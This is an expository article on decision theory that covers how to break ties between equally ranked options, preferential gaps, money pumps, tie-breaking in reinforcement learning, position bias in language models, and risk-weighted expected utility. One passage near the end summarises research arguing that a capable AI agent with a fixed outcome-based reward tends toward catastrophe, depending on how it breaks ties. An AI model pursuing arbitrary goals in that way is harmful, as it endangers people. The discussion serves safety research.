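# Breaking ties between equally ranked actions when rewards are uncertain and attitudes to risk differ

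## What it means to rank two actions equally

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person, a firm or a machine, should choose given its beliefs and values. Most of the theory concerns cases in which one option ranks above the rest, but a smaller literature in philosophy, economics and computer science deals with how to choose when two or more options tie. On the standard account of rational choice, an agent ranks options by the average value of their possible results, so it can pick among tied options by any method without losing anything. The method can matter for an agent that dislikes risk in a way the standard account does not allow, cannot put a probability on the events that matter, or is unsure which standard of value to use. Some of these agents value a coin flip between two tied options less than either option, and others value it more.

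### Expected utility, and an example of a tie

An action is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be, which the agent does not control, and an outcome is what results from taking a given action in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a stroll on a day when it may rain. The actions are going with an umbrella and going without one, and the states are rain and no rain. Without the umbrella, the stroll is very comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. With the umbrella, it is fairly comfortable either way.

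To compare the actions, she needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number that represents how much she values it, and a probability for each state, which is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely she thinks it is. Suppose she gives the three strolls utilities of 10, 2 and 8, and thinks the chance of rain is one in four.

| Action | No rain (probability 3/4) | Rain (probability 1/4) | Expected utility |
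|---|---|---|---|
| Go without umbrella | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Go with umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Going without the umbrella has an expected utility of (3/4 × 10) + (1/4 × 2) = 8, and taking it also comes to 8. An agent that maximises expected utility takes an action with the highest average, and here the two actions tie.

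This tie is sensitive to small changes, since a 26% chance of rain instead of 25% would make the umbrella the better choice. But exact ties are central to the theory because decision theorists use them to measure utility. In their classic 1944 treatment, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern followed an earlier suggestion of Frank Ramsey's. The method is to adjust the chances in a lottery between the best and worst outcomes until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and some outcome in the middle. If the walker is indifferent between a fairly comfortable stroll and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the best stroll and a 1/4 chance of the worst, then the fairly comfortable stroll sits three quarters of the way up her scale, which is what the 8 in the table means. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity axiom guarantees that such a lottery exists for every outcome in the middle, and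 therefore that ties exist.

The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we multiply every utility in the table by 4 and add 1, the two actions still tie, now at 33. Squaring the utilities would keep the three outcomes in the same order but break the tie (76 against 64), so a ranking of outcomes alone is not enough to determine whether two risky actions are tied.

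A tie also depends on how the agent has described its problem. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) points out that in real choices the agent isn't given a list of states and has to draw one up while deliberating. If a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella remembers that it is borrowed and that she tends to leave umbrellas in cafés, her decision table gets bigger and she probably no longer ranks the two actions equally.

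### Ties and gaps

A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent prefers A to B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them, which is what a tie is. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between them. Expected utility theory rules out preferential gaps because its Completeness axiom requires that at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold for any two options.

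From the outside, a gap looks much like a tie, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. We can tell them apart by improving one option slightly. Suppose a shopper is indifferent between two identical cans of soup at the same price. If the shop takes a cent off one can, she will prefer that one (assuming she cares about cents at all). *Incommensurable Values* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a different case, from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better to her. If the legal career came with a small pay rise, she would certainly prefer it to the same career without the rise, but it would be strange if the rise settled the matter against the clarinet.

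If she had ranked the two careers exactly equally, the rise would have made her prefer the legal one. Call the legal career A, the same career with the rise A+, and the musical career B. She prefers A+ to A. Suppose she is also indifferent between A and B. Preferences are supposed to be transitive, meaning that if she ranks one option at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third. She must then prefer A+ to B. She does not, so she was not indifferent between A and B.

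This is the small-improvement argument. Someone who wants to keep Completeness can resist it by insisting that she is indifferent between A and B, and also between B and A+, and concluding that her preferences are not transitive. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that the argument cannot show that Completeness is the axiom to give up unless one already has a separate reason to favour Transitivity. This seems right as a point of logic, but there is such a reason. An agent that ranks B at least as high as A+, and A at least as high as B, should be willing to swap A+ for B and then B for A. It will then pay to get A+ back, which leaves it where it started but with less money. An agent with a gap is not committed to these swaps, because it does not rank B at least as high as A+.

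Still, an agent with a gap may take either option, and if it ignores its past choices, it can make the same two swaps and end up as a lawyer without the pay rise. Swapping among truly tied options never leaves an agent with an option it ranks below the one it started with, however many swaps it makes.

Philosophers also disagree about what a gap is. Some take it to be a kind of vagueness, with no settled fact about which career is better. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, and calls such options "on a par". Others think that either one career is better or the two are equal, but the agent cannot tell which of these is true. All of them can accept the small-improvement test as a description of how the cases differ. The last view matters most for what follows, because it treats a gap as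 uncertainty about one's own values.

### Picking, choosing and Buridan's ass

In their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser named two ways of taking an option. An agent chooses when differences in its preferences determine which option it takes. It picks when it takes one of the options even though no reason favours any of them over the others. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, thinks that life is full of picking, at the grocery store, online and even in the voting booth. Pettigrew explains in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, that an agent can pick between options that are not identical if it does not know how they differ, or knows and does not care.

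People who often pick between equally ranked options tend to form habits, such as always reaching for the left-hand can. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser used this, in a footnote, against the theory of revealed preference, which holds that an agent's preferences are whatever its behaviour shows them to be. A shopper might form this habit only because she is indifferent between the cans, but an economist who watched her take the left-hand one a hundred times in a row might conclude that she prefers it. Making the right-hand can a cent cheaper would reveal her indifference, because she would switch if only the cent were at stake.

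Philosophers have long worried that picking between equally ranked options ought to be impossible. The usual illustration is a hungry ass that stands midway between two equal piles of hay, finds no reason to go to one rather than the other, and starves. The ass is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher whose theory of the will the story mocks, but the problem is older. The Islamic philosopher al-Ghazali had already described a hungry man in front of two equally tempting dates. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) collects later philosophers' reactions. Spinoza thought it irrational to regard two options as truly equal, and Leibniz thought that a decision without a preference would violate the principle that everything has a sufficient reason.

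The worry rests on confusing a reason to eat from one pile of hay with a reason to eat from that pile rather than the other. Suppose eating from either pile has a utility of 10 and standing still has a utility of 0. Because the ass is starving, it has an excellent reason to eat from the left-hand pile and exactly the same reason to eat from the right-hand pile. Both actions beat standing still by 10. The ass has no reason to eat from the left-hand pile *rather than* the right-hand one, but it would need one only if a rational action had to beat every alternative. An action is rational as long as no alternative beats it. Expected utility theory therefore rules out standing still and permits eating from either pile.

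Champagne objects that indifference cannot explain why the ass ends up going to one pile rather than the other. This is true, but it is a point about explanation. A full explanation of why the ass went left would have to mention what made it do so, perhaps a habit or a fly on its right ear, but a justification would not. Stone (2011) similarly argues in *The Concept of Picking* that when an agent's reasons fail to single out one option, the agent falls back on a cause that has nothing to do with reasons. He distinguishes this from using a formal lottery, such as a coin toss.

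Champagne also rejects the social theorist Jon Elster's proposal to bunch the tied options together. On this proposal, someone who is indifferent between a red umbrella and a blue one, and prefers both to a raincoat, has a definite preference for "an umbrella". Champagne asks why the bunching should stop there and not include the raincoat under "things that keep off the rain". The answer seems to be that the agent should bunch the options it ranks equally at the top, and it ranks the raincoat lower. But Champagne is right that bunching does not complete the choice, since nobody can carry an umbrella of no particular colour. The agent's preferences determine the set from which it may pick, and something else has to select one member.

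### Why breaking a tie costs nothing under expected utility

Whether that something else can do any harm depends on an axiom called Independence. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, it concerns any three options A, B and C and any probability p greater than zero:

A ≽ B if and only if {A with probability p, otherwise C} ≽ {B with probability p, otherwise C}.

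Mixing two options with the same third option, C, in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged. The rationale is that both mixtures give the same chance of getting C, so that chance should not affect how they compare.

Suppose A and B are tied, and consider a coin-flip mixture that yields A on heads and B on tails. We can derive its value in a few steps.

1. The agent is indifferent between A and B, so A ≽ B and B ≽ A.
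2. Let the third option C be B itself, and let p be 1/2. Applying Independence in both directions, the agent is indifferent between {A on heads, B on tails} and {B on heads, B on tails}.
3. The second of these lotteries yields B however the coin lands. The agent treats it as B. (This step uses a further assumption of the theory, that an agent judges a lottery over lotteries only by the final chances of each prize.)
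4. So the agent is indifferent between the coin-flip mixture and B, and by Transitivity between the mixture and A.

If the walker tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, she has a 3/8 chance of the stroll worth 10, a 1/8 chance of the one worth 2, and a 1/2 chance of the one worth 8. Her expected reward is 3.75 + 0.25 + 4 = 8, the same as for either action alone. This also holds if the coin is biased or if more than two options are tied.

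The proof assumes that tossing the coin does not itself lower utility and that the result is independent of the weather. A walker who carried the umbrella on exactly the wet days would have an expected utility of (3/4 × 10) + (1/4 × 8) = 9.5. If she carried it on exactly the dry days, she would get 6.5. A tie-breaking rule that is correlated with the state of the world can therefore raise or lower expected utility, even for an agent that maximises it. Such an agent never has a positive reason to toss an independent coin, because mixing equally ranked options leaves expected utility unchanged and mixing a better option with a worse one gives less than the better one alone.

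Step 2 of the proof relies on Independence, which many people violate. The best-known example is due to the French economist Maurice Allais. In a lottery with a hundred tickets, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people then choose the option with the $2,500 prize. This violates Independence because the two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, which is the same under both options. People who choose this way often explain that a 1% risk of getting nothing is worth avoiding when they could have $2,400 for sure, but hardly matters when they will probably get nothing anyway. Some philosophers regard this as a mistake, while others regard it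 as a reasonable attitude to risk and have built theories to accommodate it, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility.

### Risk, ambiguity and reward uncertainty

An agent faces risk when it knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as in a bet on a fair coin, or can reasonably act as if it did. Stefánsson uses the word this way in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, in line with a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. An agent can dislike risk and still maximise expected utility. For example, someone who values a second $100 less than the first will take a certain $100 over a coin flip between $200 and nothing. The proof above applies to her, but it fails for people like those in Allais's example, because no assignment of utilities to sums of money can capture their aversion to risk.

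Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the agent cannot settle on one probability for the relevant events. In the standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences when the prizes are the same, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. People seem to prefer bets whose chances they know.

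In both of these cases the agent knows how good each outcome would be but not which one it will get. Under reward uncertainty, the agent is instead unsure how good the outcomes would be. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and an artificial agent is built or trained to maximise that score. An agent has reward uncertainty when it has several candidate reward functions and does not know which is right. For example, a cleaning robot in front of a desk covered in papers might have two candidate functions. One gives 10 points for a clear desk and none for a cluttered one. The other gives 10 points for leaving the papers where their owner put them and none for moving them. The robot can predict exactly what the desk will look like if it tidies up, but it does not know whether that would be good. People can be in the same position, and Blume and his co-authors suggest that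 one can read a set of utility functions as a lack of confidence in one's own tastes.

Whether the robot has a tie or a gap depends on how it combines the two functions. It could give each a probability of one half and take the average, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the usual treatment of an agent who is unsure of her own values. Tidying and leaving the papers alone then tie at 5, and adding a tenth of a point to tidying under both functions would break the tie. The robot could instead prefer one action to another only when every candidate function ranks it higher. It then has no preference between the two actions, even with the extra tenth of a point, because the second function still scores leaving the papers alone far above tidying.

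## Rules for breaking a tie and what each one changes

A tie-breaking rule picks one of the options that nothing beats, sometimes using further information. At an exact tie, none of the rules below lowers expected utility for an agent that maximises it, provided the rule's result is independent of the state of the world. The rules still differ in how they affect other people and the agent's own later decisions. They differ much more when the options have a preferential gap between them.

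### A fixed order

The simplest rule is for the agent to take whichever tied option comes first in a list. Many programs follow this rule without anyone having chosen it, because the standard function for finding the largest number in a list usually returns the first one when several are tied. The result is predictable, which helps programmers reproduce faults.

Breaking ties by a fixed order can have effects that nobody intended. Suppose a delivery robot has three equally fast routes to a customer and its map lists them alphabetically. The robot will drive down Ash Street every time. This doesn't affect delivery times, but the residents of Ash Street get all the robot's traffic, and renaming the street could move that traffic elsewhere. A thief who knows the rule can predict the route and wait along it. If the robot is still learning how fast the routes are, it may never find out that Birch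 Street is faster, because it will keep taking Ash Street as long as that route is as fast as expected.

### A uniform random draw

Under this rule, the agent needs a source of randomness instead of a list. If three options tie, each gets a one-in-three chance. The robot then spreads its traffic evenly, so the thief will usually wait in the wrong place.

A uniform draw depends on how the agent counts its options. If the map lists Ash Street twice, once for each lane, the draw has four entries and Ash Street is chosen half the time. Similarly, in Champagne's umbrella example, a walker who is indifferent between taking an umbrella and going without, and who owns a red one and a blue one, will carry an umbrella two thirds of the time if she draws from all three options. She could instead toss one coin to decide whether to take an umbrella and another to decide the colour, but this requires her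 to judge which options are versions of the same thing, which the draw does not determine.

### A second criterion

The agent can also use a second ranking to compare only the options that tie on the first. If the routes are equally fast, the robot might take the quietest. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The agent then has a reason for what it does, so it is choosing rather than picking, unless the options also tie on the second ranking.

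The weakness of the rule is that the second criterion matters only when times are exactly equal, which measured times hardly ever are. Otherwise, a route that is faster by a millisecond wins however noisy it is. Ignoring small differences in time can make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose it ignores differences of up to five seconds, and Ash Street takes 100 seconds, Birch Street 104 and Cedar Street 108, with Ash the noisiest and Cedar the quietest. The robot prefers Birch to Ash and Cedar to Birch because they are quieter, but it prefers Ash to Cedar because Ash is eight seconds faster. A better repair is to give quietness a small weight in the main score, though it is then no longer a tie-breaker.

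Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, notes that economists explain various kinds of behaviour with a similar two-stage procedure for agents that have gaps. The agent first finds the options that it ranks below no other, then chooses among them by a secondary criterion. Using a secondary criterion needs more care with gaps than with ties. Suppose the person deciding between law and the clarinet uses shorter working hours as hers. The legal job is 40 hours a week, the clarinet job is 41, and the legal job with the pay rise is 42. She takes the plain legal job over the clarinet and the clarinet over the better-paid legal job. But she prefers the better-paid legal job to the plain one despite the longer hours, so she too goes in a circle.

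This cannot happen if the secondary criterion respects every strict preference she already has. Evren's method uses a single utility function that gives one option a higher score than another whenever the agent prefers it. An option with the highest score is therefore unbeaten, because any option she preferred to it would score higher. Scoring jobs by hours alone would not meet this condition, because two 40-hour legal jobs with different salaries would tie and she might pick the worse-paid one.

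### A tiny bonus from someone else

An agent can break a tie in favor of someone else who has a stake in the decision. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study a principal, such as a navigation app, that uses a limited budget of bonuses to influence an agent, such as a driver. In one example, the agent's best path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal, while another path is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal. A bonus of 1 on the second path makes the two tie at 8 for the agent, and Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that the agent then takes the path the principal prefers.

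They acknowledge that this assumption matters, because if the agent broke the tie the other way, the principal would still get only 2. They fix this by adding a tiny extra bonus to each step of the plan the principal wants. Each bonus is larger than all the later ones combined, so an agent that skips a step cannot make up the loss later. This works as long as the agent can never return to a state it has left and the principal has a single favourite among the tied plans. The extra bonuses can then add up to as little as the principal likes.

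A tiny bonus has a large effect only at an exact tie. In another of their examples, the agent gets 1 from its usual action and nothing from the action the principal wants. A bonus of 1 creates a tie, while a bonus of 0.99 changes nothing, so the principal has to know exactly where the tie is. If the agent has a gap instead of a tie, a tiny bonus may have no effect, just as a small pay rise does not settle the choice between law and the clarinet.

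Anyone who can pay can also use this rule to influence the agent's choice. A purchasing agent that is indifferent between two suppliers will buy from whichever one lowers its price by a cent. This is fine if the agent's reward function covers everything its owner cares about. But if the function leaves out, say, how the suppliers treat their workers, a one-cent discount is enough to settle a decision that matters a great deal to the owner.

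### How a coin flip across a gap can lose money

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that brings it back to where it started with less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, an academic prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. He pays a dean $20 for each exchange, and after three exchanges he has the contract he was first offered and $60 less. Danan (2010) argues in *Randomization vs. Selection* that an agent can also lose money without cyclic preferences, if it systematically randomises between options it cannot compare.

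We can put numbers on this using an example from the philosopher Seamus Bradley, in which someone has a preference gap between a scuba holiday and a safari. She would rather have the scuba holiday with an extra $50 than without it, but even with the $50, she has no preference between scuba and safari. Suppose the $50 is a voucher, she starts with the scuba holiday and the voucher, and she tosses a coin whenever she has no preference about a trade.

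| Offer | Her preference | What she does | What she then has | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap scuba and voucher for safari | None | Tosses a coin until it lands on "accept" | Safari | $0 |
| Swap safari for scuba without the voucher | None | Tosses a coin until it lands on "accept" | Scuba | $0 |
| Buy a $50 voucher for $40 | Prefers to buy | Accepts | Scuba and voucher | −$40 |

If the trader made each offer only once, the agent would have a one-in-four chance of accepting both swaps. But the trader can repeat any offer she refuses. The chance that she refuses the same swap ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand, so she is practically certain to lose money in the long run. Each of the two swaps takes two offers on average, and a full circuit takes five. After ten circuits, she has paid $400 for the holiday and voucher she started with.

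The trader profits by showing her two options at a time. She would never make this mistake if she saw all four at once (scuba and safari, each with and without the money) because, as Bradley points out, only the two with the money would then be permissible.

She could have kept her $400 by refusing the swaps, and refusing would not have gone against any of her preferences. This is true even if one says that she did nothing irrational, because each swap was permissible when she made it. Danan concludes that randomising between such options is costly compared with deliberately selecting one.

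One way she could select deliberately is to remember every option she has given up and refuse anything she ranks below one of them. She may then toss a coin over the first swap, but once she has the safari she will turn down the plain scuba holiday, because she gave up the same holiday with a voucher. Another way, which needs no memory, is to adopt one fixed set of scores that respects her preferences, as in Evren's method. For example, she might give the safari 100, scuba with the voucher 90 and plain scuba 70. She would then accept the first swap and refuse the second. If she gave scuba with the voucher 120 instead, she would refuse the first swap.

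A predictable rule can still work badly. An agent that always accepts a trade when it has no preference loses $40 every three offers, which is faster than the coin-tosser. An agent that always refuses such trades avoids this pump but can miss free gains. This second rule comes from the writer John Wentworth, and a commenter on *Why Not Subagents*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, discusses it. Suppose the agent has plain scuba and can trade it for the safari, then trade the safari for scuba with a voucher. It will refuse the first trade and so miss the free voucher.

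*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, another post from the same forum, defines two terms for describing these failures. An agent is exploitable if its preferences compel it to accept a sure loss. The coin-tosser is not exploitable, since she was always free to refuse. An agent is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. Neither the coin-tosser nor the agent that always refuses is opportunistic. The post proposes a rule for choosing over time that is meant to keep an agent with gaps from foreseeably making itself worse off.

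A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that, under this rule, the agent picks a plan when someone turns it on and then acts as if it had complete preferences. The fixed scores above have the same effect. The holidaymaker still feels no preference between scuba and safari, but someone who watched her trade would conclude that she had one. This is no drawback for a person who only wants to keep her money, but it is for a designer who gave the agent incomplete preferences to influence how it behaves.

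Exact ties don't expose her to the money pump, because swapping between tied options never leaves her with one she ranks lower. If plain scuba is worth 100 and scuba with the voucher 105, the safari cannot tie with both. If the safari is worth 105, she may toss a coin over swapping scuba with the voucher for it, but she will refuse to swap it for plain scuba. If the safari is worth 100, she will refuse to give up scuba with the voucher for it. Danan also finds that randomising between options of equal value does no harm.

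### A coin flip that beats keeping what you have

An agent that has gaps and obeys Independence may also have a positive reason to toss a coin. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) gives the example of a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. One trade would give her four more apples and two fewer oranges, and another would give her four more oranges and two fewer apples. She has a gap between each trade and what she has now. Someone then offers to toss a fair coin and make the first trade on heads and the second on tails.

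On average, the coin flip gives her one more apple and one more orange, and she would certainly prefer that to no change. Under one common theory of gaps, she would accept the flip. On this theory, she has several utility functions and prefers one option to another when all of them give it a higher expected utility. Suppose she has two, one that values an apple at 3 and an orange at 1, and another that does the reverse.

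| Option | Apples count 3, oranges 1 | Apples count 1, oranges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what she has | 0 | 0 |
| Four apples for two oranges | 10 | −2 |
| Four oranges for two apples | −2 | 10 |
| Coin flip between the trades | 4 | 4 |

The functions differ on whether each trade improves on what she has, but both rank the coin flip above it. Lederman thinks this is odd, because the flip will leave her with the result of one trade or the other, and she doesn't prefer either result to what she has. His axiom of Negative Dominance therefore requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another also prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This is hard to dispute for complete preferences, because if no outcome of the first lottery is better than any outcome of the second, then the worst outcome of the second is at least as good as the best outcome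 of the first.

The theory in the table satisfies Independence, because each of its utility functions takes expected values, but it violates Negative Dominance. Lederman proves that no preferences can satisfy both axioms, given enough gaps of this kind and some natural assumptions about them. He responds with a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens Independence.

Repeating the coin flip makes Lederman's choice look less attractive. Over 100 independent flips, the consumer has about a 99.9% chance of ending up with more apples and more oranges than she started with. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the package of 100 flips, because many of its possible outcomes are better than what she has, but not to prefer any single flip on its own. If she is offered the flips one at a time and turns down any she does not prefer, she passes up an almost certain gain. A defender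 of Negative Dominance can answer that she may accept a flip without preferring it, or decide about the whole series in advance. She then needs a rule for choosing when she has no preference, and that rule has to depend on more than the current choice.

Under Evren's method, by contrast, an agent that fills the gaps in its preferences with one compatible utility function will always trade, even though it does not prefer either trade to keeping what it has. Any fixed weighting of the two functions in the table gives at least one of the trades a score of 4 or more, while not trading always scores 0.

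Negative Dominance is more moderate than a similar axiom that the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed in 2008. Their axiom forbids a preference between two coin flips whenever the outcomes of one can be paired with the outcomes of the other so that each pair has a gap. For example, a coin flip between scuba with $50 and safari with $50 is obviously better than one between plain scuba and plain safari. But scuba with $50 has a gap with plain safari, and safari with $50 has a gap with plain scuba, so their axiom forbids preferring the first flip. Negative Dominance allows this preference because scuba with $50 is better than plain scuba.

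### Tie-breaking in agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the total reward that will follow each action if the agent acts as well as it can afterwards. When two actions have the same estimate, the agent usually picks one at random. With a single reward this is harmless, because the average reward is the same whichever action the agent picks.

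*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) shows that breaking ties at random can mislead an agent with several objectives. Its test problem has three kinds of reward, and a path's utility is twice the first reward, minus the product of the other two. The agent starts in state A, goes to either B or C, then takes one more action.

| Path | Rewards | Utility |
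|---|---|---|
| To B, then first action | (7, −1, −5) | 9 |
| To B, then second action | (7, −5, −1) | 9 |
| To C, then first action | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |
| To C, then second action | (0, −5, −5) | −25 |

The agent should go to B, where both actions are worth 9. But if it picks between them at random, it learns average rewards of (7, −3, −3) for going to B, and the utility of that average is only 5. Going to C seems better, at 7, so the agent goes there and gets 7 instead of 9.

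Whether 5 is a mistake depends on what the agent is for. Someone who cares about the outcome of each run, such as a patient who will have a treatment only once, gets 9 from B however the agent breaks the tie. For them, the loss comes from calculating the utility of an average when the agent should have averaged the utilities, not from the coin flip. But a delivery company might care only about its average time and fuel use over thousands of trips. If its utility had this form, the coin flip would be worth 5.

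Vamplew and colleagues compared three versions of the agent, which broke ties at random, by always taking the lower-numbered action, or by always taking the higher-numbered one. They ran each version 100 times for each of a range of learning rates and amounts of exploration, with 500 attempts at the problem per run, and recorded the final policy. The lower-number rule ended in the inferior policy in 1,493 fewer runs than the random rule, a difference of almost 30% of all runs. It had an unfair advantage, because going to B is the lower-numbered action in state A. But the higher-number rule, which favours C, also ended in the inferior policy in 1,385 fewer runs than the random rule, so most of the improvement came from removing the randomness.

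The random version failed most often at moderate learning rates. A low rate moves the estimate only slightly after each attempt, so it can stay close to the rewards of one action. A high rate makes the estimate jump from one action's rewards nearly to the other's. A moderate rate tends to leave the estimate near the middle, where B looks worse than C.

A fixed order did not fully solve the problem. With some settings, most or all runs still ended in the inferior policy, apparently because the agent's ranking of the two actions in B kept switching while its estimates settled. A tiny change to the rewards worked better. When Vamplew and colleagues subtracted 0.0001 from the first reward for one of those actions, even the agent with the random rule found the best policy in almost all runs. This is the same device as Ben-Porat's tiny bonus, but here it helps the agent learn instead of serving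 someone else's interests.

The experiment is best read as a demonstration from an older line of work. Its agents stored their estimates in a small table and faced a problem with only three decision points, so the figures don't show how often the fault occurs in modern systems built on neural networks. Vamplew and colleagues suspect the fault could be worse in agents that learn their estimates with a neural network, because earlier research found that such agents change their preferred action extremely often during training.

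Other agents use randomness to explore. In posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, the agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the world, draws one at random according to these probabilities, and does whatever would be best if it were true. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) extends the method from one-off choices to problems in which each action affects what the agent can do next, and discusses tie-breaking for both.

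The standard description of the method, that the agent takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, is incomplete when actions tie. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that actions A and B are equally good and C is worthless, and a 0.4 probability that only C is any good. The probabilities that A, B and C are best actions are then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to more than 1. If the agent breaks ties at random, it takes A and B 30% of the time each and C 40% of the time. If it always chooses A over B in a tie, it takes A 60% of the time and never takes B. Both rules give the same expected reward, but only the random one would let the agent discover that B is better than it thought. The problem seldom arises when the possible values form a continuous range, because exact ties are then very unlikely.

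In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if it has a fixed reward function that scores only outcomes, because no designer can supply enough information to get the function right. Their model needs a rule for choosing between tied policies. Under what they call consequentialist tie-breaking, every possible probability distribution over outcomes has a number, and the agent takes the tied policy whose distribution has the lowest. If several tied policies lead to that distribution, the agent takes the one that comes first on a separate numbered list of policies.

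In this model, an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes may be harmless or catastrophic, depending only on how it breaks ties. Its reward function gives every outcome the same score, so all policies tie. If it breaks ties with the list of policies, it follows the first policy on the list no matter what world it is in. Marklund and colleagues regard policies that use no knowledge of the world as useless but benign. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably just fall over. If the agent breaks ties with the list of outcome distributions, it uses everything it knows to bring about the earliest distribution it can reach, as an agent with an arbitrary goal would. The argument depends on arbitrary goals doing much worse than ignorant policies, but with the list of policies this agent would do exactly as well as an ignorant policy, because it would be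 following one.

Language models can have a tie-breaking rule that nobody wrote down. When asked which of two equally good answers is better, a model may tend to pick the one it read first, or the one labelled "A". Researchers call the first tendency position bias. It works like a fixed order, or like a biased coin if the model only leans towards one position. A tester can detect it by showing the model the same two answers in both orders. If the model picks whichever answer comes first both times, its choice depends on position, not content.

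Position bias does not harm the user when the options are exactly tied. To check whether the bias also affects choices between unequal options, a tester can slightly improve the second answer and see whether the model switches to it. If it doesn't, either the bias outweighs a real difference in quality or the model did not detect the improvement. Even a bias that only breaks ties can affect other people. If a shopping assistant always recommends the first of several equally good products, sellers will pay to be listed first.

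## Why a coin flip can be worth less than either option

An agent that maximises expected utility loses nothing by tossing a coin between tied options, but the proof relies on the Independence axiom. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) drops this axiom so that an agent can give more weight to bad outcomes. Such an agent can rank two gambles equally and still rank a coin flip between them below both.

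### How risk-weighted expected utility works

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) illustrates the theory with the example of a man who must choose between a risky start-up and a dull but stable job. The stable job has a utility of 4 for certain. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7).

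The expected utility of the start-up is (0.2 × 1) + (0.5 × 4) + (0.29 × 6) + (0.01 × 7) = 4.01, slightly more than the stable job. We can also get this number by working up from the worst outcome. He is certain to get a utility of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of getting at least another 2 on top of that, and a 1% chance of getting the last 1. Multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the results gives 1 + (0.8 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.01 × 1) = 4.01.

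REU changes this second calculation only by having the agent multiply each gain by r(p) instead of p, where p is the probability of getting that gain and r is the agent's risk function. Buchak's usual example of a cautious risk function is r(p) = p².

| Gain in utility | Probability of getting it | Weight when r(p) = p² | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guaranteed 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The next 3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
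| The next 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The last 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The start-up is now worth about 3.10, so he takes the stable job. If his risk function were the square root of p instead, the start-up would be worth 4.88 and he would join it.

In general, suppose an option's possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Then:

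REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r must give weight 0 to probability 0 and weight 1 to probability 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that the formula is identical to one the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. Quiggin used it to describe how people choose, whereas Buchak claims choosing this way is rational.

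Easwaran also rearranges the formula so that each outcome, rather than each gain, has a weight. In the example, failure has a probability of 0.2 but a weight of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. As long as r keeps rising, every possible outcome has a positive weight, so improving any of them makes the option better.

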